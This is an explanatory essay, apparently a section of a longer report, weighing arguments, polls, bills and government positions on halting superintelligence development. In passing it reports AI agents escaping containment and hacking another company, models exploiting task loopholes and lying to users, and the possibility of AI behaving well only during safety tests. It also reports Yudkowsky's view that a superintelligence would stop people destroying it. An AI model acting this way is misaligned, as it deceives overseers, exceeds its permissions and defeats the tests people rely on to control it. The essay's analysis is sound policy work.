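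Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves future generations for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this unsatisfactory. Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and Haggstrom thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for first publishing a calculation that leaves them out. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will use it.

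Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom's simple model counts only expected years of life, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years each for the survivors. Hardly anyone would agree to that bargain, which supports Haggstrom's doubt.

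A healthy majority that votes to wait 20 years is also deciding for people who will die in the meantime. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have less time to wait, and that people with miserable lives have less to lose. If society gives priority to those who are worst off, the best delay becomes shorter.

The basic model supports a very long halt on Yudkowsky's assumptions. Starting from a 99% risk, the best delay is 36 years if safety work removes 1% of the risk each year and 58 years if it removes 0.1%. If it removes none, nobody should ever build superintelligence. So Bostrom's argument doesn't refute someone who believes superintelligence would almost certainly be lethal. It is stronger against Scher and colleagues, who say a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt.

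Medicine could reduce the number of deaths caused by delay. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten does now. This helps supporters of a halt, since MIRI's draft permits specialised medical AI and Soares recommends it. But nobody knows whether specialised AI could achieve so much, and Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away.

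Delay would cost money too. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in technology, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Bostrom worries that a recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. But extra wealth has little effect on the best date for superintelligence in his model. Once life afterward is long and pleasant enough, making it a thousand times better barely changes that date, because the chance of living to see it matters most.

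Even if Bostrom and his critics agreed on every equation, they could still disagree about a halt, because the answer depends on how much future generations count and how quickly safety work reduces the risk. The second is a factual question, but researchers have no accepted way to measure it.

### Would a halt concentrate power?

Governments would need considerable powers to enforce a halt, and Bostrom warns that a strong apparatus of control could push the future toward totalitarianism. Tight worldwide enforcement would also leave no country where AI development could continue, so people could not easily escape a ban that was no longer needed.

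He describes how a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, waiting a few more decades suits them. Decades later, their successors will also be fairly healthy and have the same reason to wait. Competition would normally break this pattern, but a single international body with wide discretion over timing could keep extending the ban. MIRI's draft seems open to this danger, since either Washington or Beijing could refuse to end the halt.

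Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think it would create less of that risk than the present course. Other supporters explain why. TIME's *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It’s Too Late* warns that even a superintelligence that obeyed people might give absolute power to a few politicians or company heads. A guest commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI argues that every state would lose its sovereignty if nobody could control a superintelligence.

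Forecasters also think fast AI progress threatens democracy well before that point. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian today, and the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* generally expects that number to stay about the same until 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by then. Panel members who gave higher probabilities argued that AI improves tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

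This forecast is good evidence that continuing also has political dangers. It doesn't show that a halt would be safer, because the experts compared ordinary progress with rapid progress, and neither involves worldwide inspections. A halt would also leave existing models in use, and governments could still use them for surveillance.

The objection gets stronger the longer the halt lasts. In the first few years, inspectors would mostly deal with data centres, chip factories and a limited number of researchers, and ordinary people might hardly notice. If the halt lasted for decades, officials might have to control home computers or restrict research much more tightly.

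The supporters' reply assumes that a very small group, or nobody, would control superintelligence. Critics who expect many companies and countries to build it at about the same time, and to keep one another in check, have no reason to accept this, and can reasonably think that a halt would concentrate power more than continued development would. People who expect one winner, or none, should be much less afraid of the inspectors.

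### Could a halt make the danger worse?

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. In one, AI development stops while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers have far more computing power and better methods than before, a surplus that researchers call an overhang. AI then advances in a leap, and society has no chance to get used to the stages in between.

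As a rough estimate of the possible leap, suppose a halt lasts five years, while computing power per dollar grows by its recent factor of 1.3 a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A developer could then get about 900 times as much effective training compute for the same money. At the current growth rate of about 15-fold a year, that increase would take roughly two and a half years, but after the halt it would be available almost at once. The halt would still have delayed superintelligence by about two and a half years, but the world would get less warning when development resumed.

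MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms and more efficient chips partly to prevent this. If algorithms improved by only 26% a year, the five-year surplus would be about 12-fold, less than one year's progress today. Governments could also raise the ceiling on training compute in small steps, which would work well if the halt ended as planned. But if the treaty collapsed, developers could use all their chips immediately, and a race between angry former partners might be worse than the one the treaty had interrupted. The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a halt that governments are likely to abandon.

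Bostrom also fears that cautious developers would stop while careless ones continued, either in countries that refused to join or in secret programmes. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by covering every country. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but current leads are so short that it would probably not last long.

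Bostrom also worries that a military exemption would move AI work into the armed forces. He thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective inspections, might avoid this. That is a reason to prefer a treaty without exceptions to a weaker national law.

A halt could also deprive safety researchers of the models they most need to study. Bostrom argues that until human-level AI exists, researchers can work only on weaker systems and don't know what the final design will be. Once developers have built it, but before they deploy it widely, researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months at that point, followed by about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. If he is right, a pause is most valuable after human-level AI is built. Under the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth",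 he argues that developers should move quickly to human-level AI and then perhaps wait for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Supporters of a halt think a later pause would come at the most dangerous time. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Researchers can study such a system only if they can contain it, and much less capable OpenAI agents escaped in July. Bostrom would answer that developers can increase a system's capabilities slowly while they test it.

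The burst of safety progress is an unmeasured assumption in Bostrom's model. Some gain is likely, just as aircraft engineers learn more from a real aeroplane than from drawings. Whether it would be large enough to justify the approach depends on whether the first human-level systems are safe to keep in a laboratory, which people may not be able to find out without building one.

### Would something cheaper do?

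Many people who fear superintelligence prefer pacing to a halt. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Several companies in several countries would keep working towards it slowly, over perhaps a decade, instead of racing in secret. They would publish everything except their models' parameters so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, argued that a delay gives society more time to prepare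 and to solve the problems.

Miotti replies that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand", because developers would still reach superintelligence. This goes too far, because safety work could reduce the risk in the extra time. If the risk is 50% today and slowing down provides ten more years, safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year would lower it to about 17%. If safety work removes only 1% a year, the risk would still be 45%, and Miotti would be nearly right.

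A halt depends on the same safety research as pacing. If that research makes no progress, a halt has to last forever, and if it progresses quickly, pacing may provide enough time. The two policies differ most when progress is slower than people hoped, because governments would keep waiting under a halt, while developers under pacing would keep improving their models unless somebody made them stop.

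Miotti's alternative is also milder than MIRI's. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and prevent others from building it, without a global regulator. Other AI development would continue, so the world would give up much less than under a full halt. But his argument against pacing also applies to his proposal if ordinary development brings companies close to superintelligence without anyone knowing exactly how close.

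Governments could instead let developers continue until tests revealed a dangerous capability. Bostrom finds this rule attractive in theory because it would respond to evidence rather than a fixed date, but he doubts that officials could write precise enough criteria. He models a version in which developers test a finished system repeatedly, and the chance of failing each test equals the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe. In most cases, the best policy in his model is a short delay, extended if the system keeps failing.

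These tests can identify a terrible system, but they measure moderate risks poorly. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, and one with a 10% chance would pass nine times out of ten. Bostrom says the tests usually could not distinguish between the two. They may be good enough for someone who would accept either risk, but they are useless to someone who considers 10% intolerable. They would be even less reliable if an AI recognised them and behaved well during them.

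MIRI's main objection to waiting is that governments may lose the ability to impose a halt. Scher and colleagues expect delay to make it more likely that AI speeds up AI research, chips spread and more companies can make them. Miotti thinks the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years, and eventually small enough for terrorists to obtain. The timing is uncertain, but waiting clearly makes a halt harder to enforce.

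MIRI has proposed that governments prepare for a halt without starting one immediately. They would build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and check that nobody had restarted them. They could then decide whether to use it. People who want limits triggered by tests should support this too, because a trigger is of little use if nobody can then stop development. But they would wait for a clear warning before halting, while MIRI doubts that the warning would come in time.

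The remaining alternative is to let AI systems solve alignment. Bostrom expects advanced systems to speed up safety work considerably, which is one reason he wants developers to reach human-level AI quickly. If he is right, a few years with such systems could achieve more than decades of human research.

It would be hard to know whether to trust alignment research done by AI. Scher and colleagues point out that current models, especially those that reason at length, exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. A model that cheats at programming could also produce alignment research that looks correct but isn't. People can test a program by running it, but they can't safely test an alignment method by running an untested superintelligence, so they would have to judge the research by understanding it.

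An AI able to do original alignment research could probably also do research on making AI more capable. MIRI's draft aims to stop development before that point, so it would forbid the systems needed for the plan to use AI for alignment research. Researchers could still use existing models during a halt, and if those models can already do much of the work, a halt would not slow alignment research much. If the work requires stronger models, a halt might last far longer than its supporters expect, but developers would have to build those models before they had a proven way to make them safe.

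## How much support does a full halt have, and why is it still a minority view?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about two-thirds support a pause when asked only whether they support or oppose one. Far fewer choose a pause when a slowdown is also an option. Yudkowsky's full programme, which would shut down large computing clusters and allow airstrikes as a last resort, goes much further than a pause, and no major government has proposed it.

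### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Public support is best documented for slowing AI development. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

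People already felt this way before OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% held that view, 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it faster and 16% were unsure. The questions differ too much to compare the two percentages closely, but neither suggests that the summer's incidents created the public's unease.

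Support for a pause looks just as high when people can only accept or reject it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults in summer 2025, found that 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. The institute campaigns for such limits, but Verasight's similar result makes the institute's figure more believable.

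Answers change when polls offer more options. Quinnipiac University asked Americans around the end of September 2026 what should happen to the development of powerful AI. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reports the answers in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

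| Poll | Choice on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Pause to assess safety, slow down for the same purpose, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |
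| CBS News, 2026 | Several, including slowing down and stopping completely | Most would slow down, very few would stop |

The polls differ in year and wording, which may explain some of the gap between 67% and 30%. The option of a slowdown probably explains most of it, since 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted either a pause or a slowdown. Many people who accept a pause seem to want more caution, and prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one.

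The Future of Life Institute's survey leads to the same conclusion. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so well over a third must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Those two views are consistent only if these respondents expected the pause to end.

Voters support regulation even more than a halt. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that in June 2026 they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute is another advocacy group, but Quinnipiac found even more support for mandatory independent standards, at 86%.

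The most direct figure on support for a permanent ban on superintelligence comes from Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). It dates from 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors unveiled their bill, so voters were judging an outline. The bill also combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so someone who wanted only the pause might have backed the whole package.

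None of these polls included a question about military enforcement, so they don't measure support for the full programme. Even people who want AI stopped completely may not want to risk a war over it. Quinnipiac's 30% is probably a generous upper limit, because a pause was the strictest option and supporters of a full halt would presumably have chosen it. The CBS result suggests the real figure is much lower.

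Expert support is also poorly measured. In Field's survey, experts who see AI as a controllable tool have little reason to want a halt, and the others could still prefer regulation. Open letters give a better idea of what some experts want, but they can't show how common a view is because only supporters sign them.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

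Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes an unusually mixed group of signatories. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, along with evangelical leaders, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and the musician will.i.am.

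Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. On that reading, it resembles the rule that a drug company must show a medicine is safe before selling it. Drug companies know which trials to run, but nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence is safe, so for now Russell's requirement would have the same effect as a ban.

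The condition about public buy-in is new. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments would decide when to end the halt. Under the statement, the public could refuse superintelligence even after scientists agreed it was safe, perhaps because people didn't want to lose their jobs to it. But the statement doesn't specify who would measure scientific consensus or public consent.

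The statement also doesn't mention compute caps, existing clusters or enforcement, which probably helped it attract such different people. Bannon and Rice can both oppose superintelligence without agreeing on whether to enforce a ban by bombing data centres. Although their signatures are good evidence that a ban appeals across party lines, they are almost no evidence of support for the full programme.

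Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. He thought competition kept them from stopping, and he hoped the campaign would "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. His institute's 2023 letter had asked the companies to pause, and no major developer did. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time.

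### What the American and British bills would do

Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Senator Sanders announced its American counterpart, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September. He and Representative Casar unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, when, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it still had no number. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but he called it "forthcoming" in that day's press release, Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also describes an announcement.

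The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence between versions. The first version included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models already match people at many tasks, so that definition might have outlawed products on sale. In the later version, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, an AI must exceed human performance across most domains to meet this test. Both versions also cover an AI capable of disempowering humanity or overthrowing the US government.

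Even the later definition sets a lower bar than MIRI's, which requires AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A lower bar makes the ban apply earlier and leaves more room for error, but a developer could still train a system without knowing whether it would meet the definition.

The bill partly deals with this by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the AI's own functions. Casar also wants to stop AI from developing new AI without people. Inspectors could test for these things before anyone builds a superintelligence. But existing models sometimes deceive users, so the bill could outlaw systems that millions of people use unless it sets a threshold for deception.

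The sponsors would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. The department would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if someone built a superintelligence anyway, supervise its destruction. Yudkowsky would find this last duty absurd, because he expects a superintelligence to stop people from destroying it.

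The bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business.

Sobel's bill, as its supporters describe it, contains no temporary pause of this kind. Miotti, whose organisation drafted the bill, says it would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban. The table compares both bills with the main demands of the TIME essay.

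| TIME essay | Sanders and Casar's bill | Sobel's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs everywhere, with no end date | Pause advanced development in the United States until rules exist; ban superintelligence permanently | Ban superintelligence and restrict steps towards it in Britain |
| Make agreements between countries immediately | Seek an international ban and use export controls | Seek an international ban |
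| Allow no exceptions for governments | Unclear whether the ban covers the government | The ban covers the government, but the enforcement powers may not |
| Use force abroad if necessary | Prison and forced dissolution for offenders under American law | Criminal penalties under British law |

As their sponsors describe them, neither bill would close existing clusters or cap training compute at a level that falls every year. The American bill combines a timed pause with a ban that covers only superintelligence. Its pause would end once officials had written rules, which might take a year or two, whereas Yudkowsky wanted training to stop until researchers had solved a scientific problem. If the department then approved increasingly capable models, American companies could get close to superintelligence while obeying the law.

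Sanders came closer to Yudkowsky's demand about hardware in March 2026, when he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would allow existing data centres to keep operating, including those that train frontier models.

Some people in the industry support the superintelligence bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. But according to the Los Angeles Times, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control and that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027,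 when the current term ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears prefer milder measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he didn't endorse the ban and wanted "a more measured approach." Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders for faster action on existing AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

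Miotti reports that more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt Sobel's bill. They did so three days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. They need Burnham's help because private members' bills seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

### Where governments stand

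President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence" and that he would not "rein it in". In the same speech, he announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams concludes that he didn't know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning. His remark is therefore better evidence that he opposes slowing AI in general than that he has considered the risks of superintelligence and accepted them.

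Trump's vice president, J.D. Vance, has taken a different tone. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But that leaves the decision to the companies, as does the accord that Trump and technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September. The accord provides for independent evaluations of models and regular meetings on good practice, but it sets no binding federal rules, and a company could comply with it fully while training larger models.

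China hasn't publicly offered to halt either. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and spoke of balancing development with security. He left room for talks about safety but treated further development as a goal.

After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on AI, Reuters reported. These steps don't limit anyone's training, but they resemble an early stage of MIRI's plan, in which the two governments set up secure channels between officials long before they negotiate a compute cap. Representative Ro Khanna, who leads the Democrats on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants the next step to be an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

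Other governments have less to lose from restrictions, and several have asked for them. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must remain under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", which, like the declaration, falls short of a ban.

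Aguirre asked every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. He would bar companies that can't meet safety requirements from national markets. This gives countries without leading AI companies a way to apply pressure without force, though a company that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might accept the loss of a few markets.

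On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, Aguirre's institute issued a statement on the Senate results titled *The pro-human movement is winning*. Because the institute is a campaign group, its view isn't strong evidence that AI decided the election, and a victory for this movement wouldn't necessarily be one for a full halt.

Hunt argues that Britain could lead the way to a moratorium, as it helped to do with treaties on chemical weapons and landmines. Most countries have joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, China and Russia never did. A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

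### Why negotiators expect no treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators in 2026 and published the results as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie gave Shapira two main reasons: the Senate would have to approve a treaty, and governments lack the technology to check with confidence that China had stopped.

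The Senate is a serious obstacle because approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can defeat one even if everyone votes. Sanders cites a more hopeful precedent, the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan's 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles passed the Senate by 93 votes to five. But it came with detailed on-site inspections, and the missiles were large objects that inspectors could count and watch being destroyed. The precedent therefore supports the Harrises' point about verification as much as it supports Sanders.

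The Harrises expect a deal only after a disaster they call an "AI Chernobyl". Jeremie imagined, for example, 93 million people losing power for a month and two million of them dying. Trump would then negotiate directly with Xi, and the Harrises want the United States to have enforcement tools ready beforehand.

A deal between presidents could avoid a Senate vote, but the next US president could abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with the Iran nuclear agreement, which Barack Obama had never submitted as a treaty. A slowdown of a few years might survive under such a deal, but a halt lasting decades would need the support of one president after another.

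The negotiators' views deserve weight because they know how such talks go, though the Harrises chose whom to interview and summarised the answers. The negotiators also assume that present conditions will continue, so their forecast doesn't rule out a treaty if verification improves or public opinion changes. MIRI's supporters dislike the plan for a different reason. It depends on a disaster severe enough to frighten two governments but mild enough for people to recover from, and they doubt that the world can rely on getting one.

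### Why more people don't support a full halt

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of Americans were worried that future AI could threaten human survival, yet only 30% chose a pause, so a lack of fear doesn't explain the public's position very well. But worry can mean anything from a 1% risk to near-certainty, and earlier sections found that those two beliefs justify very different policies. The Future of Life Institute found that two-thirds of adults thought significant harm to humanity was likely if developers built advanced AI without proper safeguards. People who believe that have good reason to demand safeguards, but they have reason to demand a halt only if they also doubt that any safeguards could work.

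Lower estimates of the risk partly explain why some experts don't support a halt. LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction at zero, has no reason to give up useful AI to prevent it. But a high estimate isn't enough to make someone support a halt. According to The Straits Times, Evan Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade, yet he works as a scientist at Anthropic, which builds frontier models. Some people in his position believe careful developers reduce the danger by continuing to compete.

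Many people also doubt that anyone can stop AI. Half the respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and a majority thought somebody would eventually build superhuman AI. The negotiators' views give this pessimism some expert support. It can also be self-fulfilling, because politicians won't spend effort on a treaty that nobody expects to succeed. The polls don't show how many people would support a halt if they thought it would work.

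Money explains the behaviour of companies and politicians better than that of voters. AI companies have put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm campaigns, according to Common Dreams, and investment in data centres is lifting the American economy. A politician who backed a halt could face well-funded opponents and be blamed for a recession. But the campaign spending doesn't prove that anyone in Congress voted differently because of it. Trump also made an economic argument, telling the UN that he wouldn't stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

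Many voters have an economic reason to want AI slowed down. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, roughly as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Someone with his worries might welcome a halt, but rules on automation would also help him without requiring a treaty with China.

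There is stronger evidence for national rivalry as an explanation, especially in what leaders say. At the UN, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the American lead. Casar has met people, including some in the industry, who oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Several company leaders say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too.

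Voters care less about the race than their leaders do, and the answer again depends on the question:

- In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI.
- In AP-NORC's, slightly under half called it extremely or very important.
- When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of the world first.
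- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a similar split for Fox News in December 2025, with eight in ten voters for a careful approach and two in ten for rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

Most people apparently want both safety and a lead, and choose safety if they can't have both. But a careful approach can mean testing models before release, so these answers don't show that voters would accept a halt by the United States alone. Views also differed by party, with about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thinking AI was developing too fast. Republicans were also more likely to stress competition. A president who relies on Republican voters is therefore under less pressure to slow down than the national figures suggest.

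The supporters of a halt also started late. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022. Jeremie Harris says that in 2020 several people at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of work on AI safety, told him and his brother not to discuss the subject with the US government. They feared that officials would ignore the danger, notice only that the technology was powerful, and start a Manhattan Project to build it. This is one man's recollection, but it fits with how little the field engaged in politics before the TIME essay. The campaign began in earnest in 2023, so it has had little time to persuade people of something so drastic. By May 2026, many voters at least wanted the government to act. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

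### Did the talk of airstrikes hurt the cause?

The evidence that people reject a halt because of its language of force is mostly anecdotal. Critics such as Marc Andreessen seized on the word "airstrikes" in 2023. The Harrises take the danger from AI very seriously and want tools to enforce a deal. But when Shapira asked whether governments should get bombs ready for rogue data centres, Jeremie answered that this was a disagreement with Yudkowsky and that "Certain things don't have to be said." Miotti writes of "credible deterrence" without saying what it might involve. Politicians and campaigners have apparently decided that they do better when they don't mention airstrikes. They may be right, but they haven't tested this.

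Bluntness about extinction seems to have done less harm. In 2023 few politicians would have repeated Yudkowsky's warning. By September 2026 Sanders was calling AI "an existential threat to humanity" and saying he would rather be an alarmist than a grandfather asleep at the wheel. The essay doesn't deserve much credit for this, because three years had passed and AI agents had begun breaking into other companies' systems. The British parliamentarians were responding to Coxon, who was about as blunt as Yudkowsky but had just left a leading AI company. That suggests people will listen to a stark warning when they trust the person giving it and can see some evidence for it.

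Yudkowsky wants the threat of force stated openly so that no government misjudges it. That is a good reason to put the threat in a treaty, but campaigners don't have to lead with it in a magazine. But if they leave it out, they may win support from people who would abandon the ban at the first confrontation with a country that refused to comply. Pollsters could measure this problem by describing the same treaty to two random groups of voters, mentioning airstrikes to only one, and comparing the answers.
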